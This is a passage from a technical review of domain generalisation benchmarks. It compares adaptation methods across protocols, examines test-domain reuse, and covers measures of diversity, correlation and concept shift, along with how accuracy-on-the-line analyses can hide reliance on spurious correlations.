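CORAL, MMD and DANN try to make features from different domains similar, and all three ideas came from adaptation. DomainBed's version of MMD follows a 2018 generalisation paper, but adaptation researchers were already using the measure in 2015. The three methods have a clear order within each protocol, and the two orders are opposite. DANN is the best of the three in Musgrave and colleagues' adaptation runs, 3.1 points above no adaptation, and the worst in DomainBed, 2.1 points below ERM. CORAL is the worst of the three in the adaptation runs and the best in DomainBed.

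Hyperparameter selection doesn't explain the reversal. Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to select hyperparameters, while the DomainBed column reports results selected without them. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also selected with labels from the test domain, they got 68.6 for CORAL, 67.0 for MMD and 65.6 for DANN, the same order as before.

A formula from Peng and colleagues helps to explain why a method's value in one field need not carry over. They train a network to reduce the following distance, where $X_i$ stands for the features of images from training domain $i$, $X_T$ for those from the target, and $N$ for the number of training domains:

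$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_T^k)\right\|_2+\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_j^k)\right\|_2\right)$$

With $k=1$ this compares the average features of two domains, and with $k=2$ it compares the averages of the squared features. The first inner sum measures how far each training domain is from the target, and the second measures how far the training domains are from each other. A generalisation method has no access to $X_T$, so it can compute only the second sum.

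Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the target error that depends on the distances to the target. Their case for also reducing the distances between training domains rests on the triangle inequality: for any distance $d$, domains 1 and 2, and target $T$,

$$d(1,T) + d(2,T) \ge d(1,2)$$

If two training domains are far apart, the target cannot be close to both. Aligning them removes that obstacle, but they could coincide exactly and still both be far from the target. Alignment in domain generalisation therefore relies on the assumption that whatever gives paintings and photos similar features in the network will also work for clipart.

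Having the target images is no guarantee either. On DomainNet, with the other five domains combined into one source, Peng and colleagues got 32.9% without adaptation and between 29.6% and 32.6% with four adaptation methods, including DANN. (In their single-source tests these four ran on AlexNet, so an older network may be part of the reason.)

These methods may also have had an advantage on Office-Home. Peng and colleagues cite the original CORAL paper among those that used Office or Office-Caltech. Both datasets contain Amazon product pictures, as does Office-Home's product domain, which Venkateswara and colleagues compare to the Amazon part of Office. CORAL's designers may therefore have made choices that suit such pictures. In the first DomainBed results, CORAL's lead over ERM is larger on Office-Home (1.1 points) than on any of the other four natural-image datasets. But the results don't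 show that the domain adaptation methods had an advantage there. The CORAL and ERM scores have uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.5, DANN scores below ERM, and MLDG beats ERM by 0.7 points even though it was designed for generalisation.

### When one field's training images are the other's test images

When Office-Home's clipart domain is the target, an adaptation method trains on all 4,365 clipart images, and DomainBed tests on about 3,492 of the same images. Both practices are valid within their own fields. Test data would leak, however, if a generalisation experiment reused something learned in adaptation, such as a network already adapted to the clipart images. This is easy to avoid, and the example is hypothetical.

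Musgrave and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a method would gain from having seen the exact test images, because they kept 20% of each target domain out of training. Averaged over the methods that beat the source-only model, accuracy on Office-Home was 67.9% on target images used in training and 67.5% on the held-out images. On Office, it was 86.7% on the images used in training and 85.4% on the held-out ones.

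Musgrave and colleagues also used the labels of the first group of images to choose among 100 hyperparameter settings for each method and transfer. The 0.4 points on Office-Home therefore include the benefits of both training on those images and tuning on their labels. That is a small effect for two kinds of reuse combined, but it comes from a single study with a fixed budget, and a whole field makes many more attempts.

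### Years of public scores

Researchers can fit their methods to a test domain without ever training on it. They read which ideas scored well on Office-Home's clipart, for example, then build on those and drop the rest. After enough rounds of this, the remaining methods may suit that clipart in particular.

Three years before DomainBed, Venkateswara and colleagues introduced Office-Home in a paper that reported scores for CORAL, DANN and an MMD-based method on all 12 transfers. Adaptation researchers have also used the target labels heavily. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) already noted that some groups tuned on them. Musgrave and colleagues later checked 49 adaptation papers from major conferences. Official code existed for 35 of them, and in 30 of those cases the code used all the target labels to select models. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark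 Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) also says that most adaptation papers do this.

Luck alone could make the best of many methods look better than it is. Suppose 100 methods all had the same true accuracy on Office-Home, about 67%, and made their errors independently. With DomainBed's roughly 12,470 test images, the average over the four domains would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The best of 100 results typically lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would appear about one point better than it really was. Real methods make many of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but one point is about the size of CORAL's lead over ERM.

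Evidence that this kind of selection has distorted the results is much harder to find. In the Office-Home results of 2021 papers, the best method's average lead over DANN reached 20.3 points on one transfer, while the largest lead in Musgrave and colleagues' own runs was 7.9. This difference is more likely to be due to earlier papers testing DANN poorly than to selection, because Musgrave and colleagues used the same old domains, and methods that had adapted to those domains would have kept their advantage.

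There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is large. If years of target scores had shaped the specialised methods to fit these domains, those methods should beat ERM on them, and in DomainBed they mostly don't. (ERM isn't free of this influence either, since people chose its data augmentation knowing what the domains look like.) Adaptation scores would also have been a poor guide to generalisation. DANN scored 44.9 in the 2017 Office-Home results and CORAL scored 37.9, but CORAL is the better of the two for generalisation. The CORAL in that comparison was at a disadvantage because it worked on fixed features.

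Image classification offers more counter-evidence. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose original test images researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old ones generally did better on the new ones too, so heavy reuse had not produced a false ranking.

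That result is more reassuring about overfitting to individual images than about overfitting to domains. The new ImageNet images were meant to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they could reveal whether models had adapted to particular images. The same is true of the target images that Musgrave and colleagues held out. If methods have adapted to clipart as a style, they will also do well on new clipart, and only a new style would reveal the problem. A fair test would be to run methods developed on Office-Home's four domains on a fifth domain with the same 65 classes, and check whether their ranking stays the same and their leads over ERM persist.

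When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz select hyperparameters with test-domain labels, they allow each method only 20 looks at the test accuracy. They also mention a technique from differential privacy, which adds random noise to each reported accuracy so that researchers can safely reuse the same labelled set more often. Neither measure works very well across a whole field, because each new paper gets another 20 looks, and noise only helps if the labels are private, whereas anyone can download Office-Home with its labels.

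## What kinds of distribution shift the datasets contain

A benchmark can only show that a method works if its test domains differ from its training domains in the way the method is meant to handle. When sketch is the test domain in PACS, the classifier is tested on line drawings after training only on other kinds of image. In Colored MNIST, the same two colours appear in every domain, and only the link between colour and label changes. A method that handles one of these shifts may not help with the other.

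### The two measures in the PACS paper

Li and colleagues wanted to show that the domains in PACS lie further apart than those in VLCS. They ran the images through a pretrained network, averaged the features from a late layer over each domain, and applied a softmax, which turns the averages into positive numbers that sum to one. They could then treat each domain as a probability distribution and compare domains with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD), which is zero when two distributions are identical:

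$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,\,j}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KLD}(P_i \,\|\, Q_j)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_j$ are the distributions for the $i$th of $n$ training domains and the $j$th of $m$ test domains, and $\lambda_i$ adjusts for the unequal sizes of the training domains. PACS scored clearly higher than VLCS.

Averaging the features discards their relationship to the labels. If half the digits in every Colored MNIST domain are red, the average features barely differ between domains and the divergence is close to zero, but a classifier that relies on colour will still fail. The average also changes when only the class proportions change, so the uneven shares of people across the VLCS domains affect it too.

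The other measure is the accuracy lost when the test domain is unseen, which is 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. Li and colleagues assumed that accuracy within a domain is an upper bound, so that the loss shows how much a domain generalisation method could gain. Unlike the divergence, this measure changes when a link between colour and label breaks. But it can't separate the causes, because an unfamiliar style, a broken correlation and a different mix of classes could each lower accuracy by ten points. The figures are also specific to AlexNet, and a better network would lose a different amount on the same images.

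### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed separate measures for two kinds of shift. They divide the features of an image into those that determine its label, such as the shape of the animal, and all the others, such as the background. They assume that the first set relates to the label in the same way everywhere, so any difficulty comes from the second set. Write $z$ for the values of these other features, and let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of them (the set $\mathcal{S}$) and the rest occur in both (the set $\mathcal{T}$). Then

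$$d_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$d_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} w(z)\,c(z)\, dz$$

where $w(z) = \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}$ is a weight and $c(z) = \sum_{y}|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|$ is the total change in the label probabilities.

Diversity shift, $d_{\text{div}}$, is half the total probability of features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift, $d_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the label probabilities change for features that occur in both. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two distributions, so features that are rare in either one have little effect. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

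Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, the background is the only other feature, and half the animals are cows in both the training and test sets.

| Background | Share of training images | Share of test images | Cows among these, training | Cows among these, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.50 | 0.32 | 90% | 50% |
| Sand | 0.50 | 0.32 | 10% | 50% |
| Snow | 0 | 0.36 | – | 50% |

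Snow never occurs in training, so it alone makes up $\mathcal{S}$, and

$$d_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 - 0.36| = 0.18$$

Grass has a weight of $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.32} = 0.4$. The probability of "cow" given grass falls by 0.4 and that of "camel" rises by 0.4, a total change of 0.8. Sand has the same weight and the same total change, so

$$d_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.8) = 0.32$$

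The two numbers aren't independent, because each background counts towards only one of them and their sum can't exceed 1. If snow made up 84% of the test images, with 8% each for grass and sand, diversity shift would rise to 0.42 and correlation shift would fall to 0.16, although grass would be just as misleading as before. A low correlation shift can therefore mean either that the background cues are reliable or that the training and test images share few backgrounds.

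### How a classifier supplies the features

Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs that don't determine the label. Ye and colleagues extract such features by training a network to predict which of the training and test domains an image came from. To predict this well, the network has to learn whatever differs between the domains. It also receives the image's label, which matters for Colored MNIST because a red digit could come from any domain, but a red digit with a particular label is more likely in some domains than in others.

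The network reduces each image to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues estimate $p$ and $q$ by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves up. They approximate the integrals with 10,000 sampled points. Because bell curves never reach zero, Ye and colleagues count a feature as absent wherever its estimated density is below $10^{-12}$.

The table gives the estimates. CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. NICO contains photos of animals and vehicles in various surroundings.

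| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

Ye and colleagues also class VLCS as a diversity-shift dataset but give no estimate for it. They largely created the correlation shift in CelebA and NICO themselves. In their version of NICO, most training animals are in forests or on grass and most vehicles are on snow or beaches, and they swap these backgrounds in the test set.

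Colored MNIST provides a check on the method because its true correlation shift is known. If both colours are equally common, and colour agrees with the label for a share $\rho$ of the digits, the formula for correlation shift reduces to the difference between the training and test values of $\rho$. For true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are somewhat low but in the right order. The maximum mean discrepancy stayed at or below 0.01 in the same test, so it would have missed the shift.

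The estimates of diversity shift for PACS vary much more. With ResNet-18 they ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, depending on the test domain and the random split. With a different family of networks, one estimate reached 2.68, even though diversity shift can't exceed 1. The estimated correlation shift stayed below 0.02 in every run. So the method seems good enough to sort datasets into two groups, but a claim that PACS has nearly five times the diversity shift of Office-Home would need better evidence.

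Terra Incognita's correlation shift of zero is less informative than Office-Home's. Terra Incognita has a diversity shift of 0.92, which limits its correlation shift to at most 0.08. Each camera has its own background, and a classifier may well learn to associate a certain bush with raccoons, but that bush doesn't appear at the next camera. Office-Home's diversity shift is low, so its correlation shift could have been much higher.

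Neither measure covers label shift, a change in how common each class is. Ye and colleagues assume there is none, and they sample every class equally often when they train the environment classifier. Their estimates therefore describe balanced versions of the datasets, whereas researchers test methods on the unbalanced originals. *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats label shift as a separate problem on PACS and VLCS. On VLCS, its method clearly beat an earlier one that corrects only for changes in how each class looks.

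### How the ranking of methods changes

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and fifteen other methods on both groups of datasets, mostly with ResNet-18. The diversity group was PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. The correlation group was Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise.

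No method had a positive total in both groups. The table shows the five methods that had a positive total in one group, plus IRM. RSC trains a network while switching off the features it relies on most, VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss. The columns of points give each method's mean accuracy minus ERM's, calculated from the published accuracies.

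| Method | Diversity: total score | Diversity: points vs ERM | Correlation: total score | Correlation: points vs ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| MMD | +2 | −0.9 | −1 | +5.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | −0.1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| VREx | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +8.6 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | −1.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| IRM | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | +9.9 |

The scores only weakly support the idea that a method's value depends on the kind of shift. ERM's error bar on PACS was 0.0, so SagNet received a full point there for reaching 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. VREx and GroupDRO have positive totals in the correlation group only because of their results on Colored MNIST, since both stayed within ERM's error bars on CelebA and NICO.

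The large gains in the last column also come from Colored MNIST, where ERM got 29.9%, VREx 56.3% and IRM 60.2%. ERM does worse than chance because colour predicts the wrong label in the test domain. MMD's 50.7% is about 21 points above ERM but only around chance, since the two classes are roughly equal in size. Its model may have stopped relying on colour without learning anything about shape. No method beat ERM by a wide margin on the two photo datasets, so Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

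### The measures and dataset of NICO++

*NICO++*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, instead divides shifts into covariate shift, a change in which images occur, and concept shift, a change in the rule that assigns labels to images. Under concept shift, the same picture might count as class A in one domain and class B in another. Concept shift differs from correlation shift. Moving camels from sand to grass changes the correlation between background and label, but the images are still labelled "camel", so the rule hasn't changed.

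To define covariate shift, they ask how differently two classifiers can behave on the training and test images. Let $L_{tr}(h_1, h_2)$ and $L_{te}(h_1, h_2)$ be the average disagreement between classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ on each. Then

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1, h_2}\left|L_{tr}(h_1, h_2) - L_{te}(h_1, h_2)\right|$$

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be any functions and disagreement means giving different labels, this equals half the total difference between the two image distributions. For concept shift, let $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ be the true labelling rules of the training and test domains:

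$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} = \max\{L_{tr}(f_{tr}, f_{te}),\; L_{te}(f_{tr}, f_{te})\}$$

The version with a minimum in place of the maximum is $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier's test error $\varepsilon_{te}$ lies between two limits that depend on its training error $\varepsilon_{tr}$:

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{tr} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{te} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{tr} + M_{\text{cov}} + M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$$

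They conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. If the labelling rules conflict between domains, no method can do well without information about the test domain.

NICO++ has 80 classes. Its images are all photographs, and its domains are surroundings and conditions such as grass, water, autumn and dim light. Ten domains are common to all classes, and each class has ten more of its own, such as an action or a camera angle. To build the dataset, Zhang and colleagues searched the web for phrases like "dog sitting on grass", downloaded over a million pictures, and kept the 232,400 on which two annotators agreed about both class and domain. In the standard test, a model is trained on four common domains and tested on two unseen ones. With ResNet-50, ERM averages 77.4% accuracy and the best of 19 other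 methods 79.2%, while a model trained on images from the test domains gets 89.3%.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' estimates. The last column shows the lowest test error that a classifier with no training error can have under their inequality.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (maximum) | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 | 21% |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.523 | 27% |
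| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.505 | 27% |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 | 31% |
| NICO | 0.276 | 0.298 | 2% |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0% |

NICO++ ranks first on both measures, but the same people designed the measures and the dataset. Three of them had also created NICO, which has the second-lowest concept shift. NICO++'s lead over PACS in covariate shift is well within the published uncertainties (±0.031 and ±0.053). *ODP-Bench* (2025) repeats the finding that NICO++ has less concept shift and more covariate shift than other datasets, but it cites Zhang and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate check.

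A more serious problem is that the concept-shift estimates appear too high. If the PACS estimate were correct, a classifier that fits its training data perfectly could not exceed 79% on the test domains, but ERM with a ResNet-50 gets 85.5%. On VLCS the limit would be 73%, and ERM gets 77.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Zhang and colleagues use two training domains where DomainBed uses three. Still, the likely cause is how they estimate the labelling rules. They train one model on the training domains and another on the test domains, and try each on the other's images. A model trained on photos will mislabel many sketches of houses, and this counts as concept shift, although a sketched house is still a house. The estimate is in effect a version of the cross-domain accuracy loss in the PACS paper, and it can't show that the labels in PACS conflict.

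Zhang and colleagues fairly criticise OoD-Bench for assuming that the labelling rule never changes and for having to separate the features that determine the label from the rest, which can be hard or impossible. Their measures avoid this step, but they do not separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of changed labels.

### What a suite of mostly diversity shift can show

Of the seven datasets in the first release of DomainBed, only Colored MNIST mainly tests correlation shift. Rotated MNIST tests diversity shift, since its test angle never occurs in training. Papers that report only the five natural-image datasets leave out correlation shift almost entirely. IRM is designed to ignore cues whose link to the label changes between domains. On datasets where hardly any shared cues change in this way, IRM could ignore them perfectly and still score no higher than ERM, so a tie on these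 datasets is not evidence against IRM.

Even if a suite adds correlation-shift datasets, a single average over all of its datasets can mislead. Over all seven datasets in Ye and colleagues' study, IRM averages 71.4% and ERM 67.3%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM is 0.3 points behind ERM. Someone who saw only the overall average might choose IRM for a new hospital's tissue images, even though its lead comes from Colored MNIST. Separate averages for the two kinds of shift would prevent this mistake.

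CORAL is an example of a method that does not address one kind of shift. Each colour is equally common in every Colored MNIST domain, so the mean and variance of colour already match. CORAL only aligns such statistics, so it does not discourage a model from using colour. Ye and colleagues measured 30.0% accuracy for CORAL and 29.9% for ERM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also reports that CORAL fails on Colored MNIST, and attributes this to the fact that methods that only match features ignore labels.

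NICO++ allows a comparison of two kinds of shift on photographs. In one setting, each class has its own dominant surroundings in training, and those surroundings can appear with another class in the test. In another, Zhang and colleagues choose the domains so that the dominant surroundings are not linked to the label. StableNet, a method that reweights training images, beats ERM by 3.2 points in the setting with spurious correlations (77.4% against 74.2%) but by only 0.2 in the other. RSC beats ERM by 1.0 in the first and loses by 2.3 in the second. The two settings differ in other ways too, and several of the NICO++ researchers also developed StableNet, but the results are what one would expect if the kind of shift determines which method helps.

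### Whether the groups still hold for modern backbones

PACS still has diversity shift by definition, because the labelled training images contain no examples of the test style, but this shift is no longer much of an obstacle for modern networks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained only a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features and reported average accuracy on PACS of 95.0% with the smallest of three CLIP models and 98.6% with the largest. With the largest model, accuracy was 95.4% even on the hardest test domain. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls both PACS and VLCS near-saturated with a mid-sized CLIP model, while Office-Home and DomainNet still show differences between methods.

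Pretraining data probably explains much of this. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the styles in CLIP's training data and found that a wide variety is critical for generalising to a new style. Ye and colleagues' definition compares the test domain only with the labelled training domains, so it doesn't account for what a backbone learned in pretraining. PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81 and was hard for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, but that score is a poor guide to how hard PACS is for CLIP.

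Correlation shift, by contrast, is still a problem. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) resampled CelebA into 720 small tasks with different mixtures of spurious correlation, label shift and covariate shift. Each task divides the images into groups by class and attribute, such as blond men. The paper compared ERM with four methods that compensate for unequal groups, for example by discarding examples from the larger ones, and measured the error on the worst group. With linear probing on CLIP, this error averaged 49.1% for ERM and 41.4% for the best single method. Choosing the best method for each task reduced it to 36.3%.

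That last figure is partly luck, because it comes from choosing methods by their test results. Jiang and Teney trained a small network to choose a method for each task based on the task's measured shifts and size, before running any method on it. This gave 39.1%, which is 2.3 points better than using the best single method for every task. The gain with ResNet-18 features was 2.1 points, so knowing the kind and size of the shift was about as useful with CLIP as with the older network. The five methods don't include CORAL or IRM, so the result supports the general principle rather than the rankings from 2021.

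Researchers still distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift, including outside image recognition. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed connected regions from 40 tables of numerical data and tested models on those regions. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. They state that they studied only diversity shift, so the result is no reason to prefer smooth curves when a correlation in the training data no longer holds.

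## Whether the benchmarks test reliance on spurious correlations

A benchmark can reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation only if this reliance lowers accuracy on the test domain. Stanford HAI gives a medical example from a 2019 study of lung images. Many of the images labelled as collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, and the model learned to detect the tube. Such a model can miss patients who still need a diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital would not expose this problem if most of the images there also came from patients already under treatment, because the tube would still predict the label and the model would score well.

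Ye and colleagues looked for correlation shift in features extracted from the images and found little or none in most of DomainBed. Another approach needs only the accuracies of many trained models.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution, varying the architecture, hyperparameters, amount of data and length of training. They tested each model on held-out data from the same distribution and on data from a different one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

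They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, so it spreads out the accuracies near 100%. With this scaling the points often fall very close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it, the line accounts for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For models tested on satellite images from later years, the figure is 98.4%. Training for longer or on more data usually moves a model along the line.

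Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. On photos from new camera traps, the line accounts for 88% of the variation among pretrained networks but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

Many researchers found the lines encouraging. If models gained in-distribution accuracy from cues that fail elsewhere, some of the models that scored best in distribution should do badly out of distribution, and this seemed rare.

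### An example with two features

Take the cows ($y = 1$) and camels ($y = -1$) again, in equal numbers. The classifier now sees two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background:

$$x_1 = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = r\,y + \text{noise}$$

The two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The link between shape and label never changes. The strength of the link between background and label is $r$, which is 1 in training. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$, so $w$ is the weight it gives to the background. The quantity $y(x_1 + w x_2)$ has mean $1 + wr$ and variance $1 + w^2$, and the prediction is right when this quantity is positive, so

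$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{1 + wr}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right)$$

| Classifier | Link kept ($r = 1$) | Link halved ($r = 0.5$) | Link reversed ($r = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only ($w = 0$) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Some background ($w = 0.5$) | 91.0% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| Equal weights ($w = 1$) | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

ERM would end up near $w = 1$, the equal weighting, which has the highest accuracy when the link is kept. If the test domain reverses the link, the classifier with equal weights does no better than guessing. If the link only halves in strength, it still beats the classifier that uses only shape, so a benchmark with this shift would reward reliance on the background even though the correlation has changed. The equal-weight classifier falls behind the shape-only one when $r$ drops below $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41.

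*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, states a condition of the same form. A test domain is suitable when the non-causal correlations seen in training either reverse there or become weak enough relative to the noise.

Colored MNIST has a version that meets this condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) labels its three domains +90%, +80% and −90%, where the sign gives the direction of the link between colour and label. The baseline methods do well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding a fourth domain at −80% brings the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one, because the training data then always includes a domain where the link is reversed. By the same logic, the three-domain version tests reliance on colour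 only when −90% is the test domain. When +90% or +80% is the test domain, the training data includes the −90% domain, which nearly cancels the link.

### Why a line suggests a misspecified benchmark

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* challenges the optimistic reading of the lines and calls a benchmark misspecified if its shifts don't make reliance on spurious correlations harmful. On such a benchmark, ERM can do best by using every correlation in the training data, so its success is not evidence that spurious correlations are harmless in general.

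The core of the argument is that a harmful shift has to reverse the order of some classifiers. In the example, the classifier with equal weights beats the shape-only classifier in distribution and loses to it when the link reverses. No rising line can pass close to both. The formal definition of accuracy on the line, which goes back to Miller and colleagues, requires a number $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that

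$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } f$$

where ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and $a$ is positive for a rising line. The classifier with equal weights has probit accuracies of 1.41 and 0, so $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 1.41, which is far too large to call the pattern a line.

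So a strong line is a warning sign. Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite of datasets from practical applications, and found lines in most of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a later paper led by Salaudeen, reports correlations between the two probit accuracies. In DomainBed, the correlation is 0.81 for PACS with sketch as the test domain, 0.95 for VLCS with LabelMe, and 0.89 for Terra Incognita with the camera L46. In WILDS, it is 0.99 and 0.80 for two test hospitals in Camelyon17, and 0.98 for CivilComments, where a classifier must recognise toxic comments from news sites.

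However, the definition covers all classifiers, and an experiment covers only the ones somebody trained. Suppose that every model in the example gives the background the same weight $w$, but that the models differ in how well they pick up both features. Let a model of quality $q$ receive both signals at $q$ times their full strength. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{1 + wr}{1 + w}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

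With $w = 0.5$ and a reversed link, this is a straight rising line with a slope of one third. Yet the best of these models would improve from 67.3% to 84.1% on the test domain if it ignored the background. If trained models fall on a line, spurious cues could therefore be harmless, or they could harm all the models in much the same way.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) suggests that the second case can occur with real classifiers. It searches for a pairing of objects with backgrounds that makes the objects hard to recognise. The hardest pairing lowers the average accuracy of 18 classifiers from 49.8% to 42.4%. The test for reversals finds none among the 127 pairs of classifiers in which one is reliably ahead of the other. So a misleading background can lower accuracy by about seven points without making the better classifiers look worse than the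 others.

This weakens the inference that a benchmark contains no harmful spurious correlation because models lie on a line. A weaker form of the practical complaint still holds. If the existing models all lie on a line, their results do not yet show that the benchmark can separate a model that avoids spurious cues from one that doesn't. A more direct test would be to evaluate a model deliberately trained to ignore the suspected cue.

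### Searching for images where the line reverses

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* starts from the possibility that a test domain contains two groups of images. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy would do better on the larger group, as usual, but worse on the smaller one. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy over the whole domain would then hide the smaller group.

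Its search method, OODSelect, begins with up to 4,200 trained models per dataset. A table records whether model $i$ classifies test image $j$ correctly ($Z_{ij} = 1$) or not ($Z_{ij} = 0$). If $s_j$ is 1 for the selected images and 0 for the others, the accuracy of model $i$ on the selection is

$$\text{acc}_i^{s} = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The search looks for a selection of fixed size $S$ that minimises the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and $\text{acc}^s$. There are too many selections to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, penalises values that don't sum to $S$, and optimises them by gradient descent without changing the models.

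The table gives the largest selection for which the correlation is −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Dataset and test domain | Pearson, all test data | Largest selection | Share of test data | Pearson, selection | Spearman, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
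| PACS, sketch | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |

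On more than three quarters of the X-ray test images, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse, although in-distribution and test accuracy had a strong positive correlation over all the images. On 1,000 of the Terra Incognita images, the correlation was −0.77.

The PACS result is much weaker. Its Pearson correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, and its Spearman correlation has the opposite sign. The two measures also differ in sign for hospital 5, although both are negative for a selection of 15,000 images. The paper says that switching to Spearman leaves its conclusions unchanged. That is true for the X-rays, Terra Incognita and VLCS, but not for PACS, where the Spearman correlation is positive for every selection of 50 images or more. The paper concedes that a selection as small as the one for PACS may be too noisy to be informative.

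### Real failures or a selection effect

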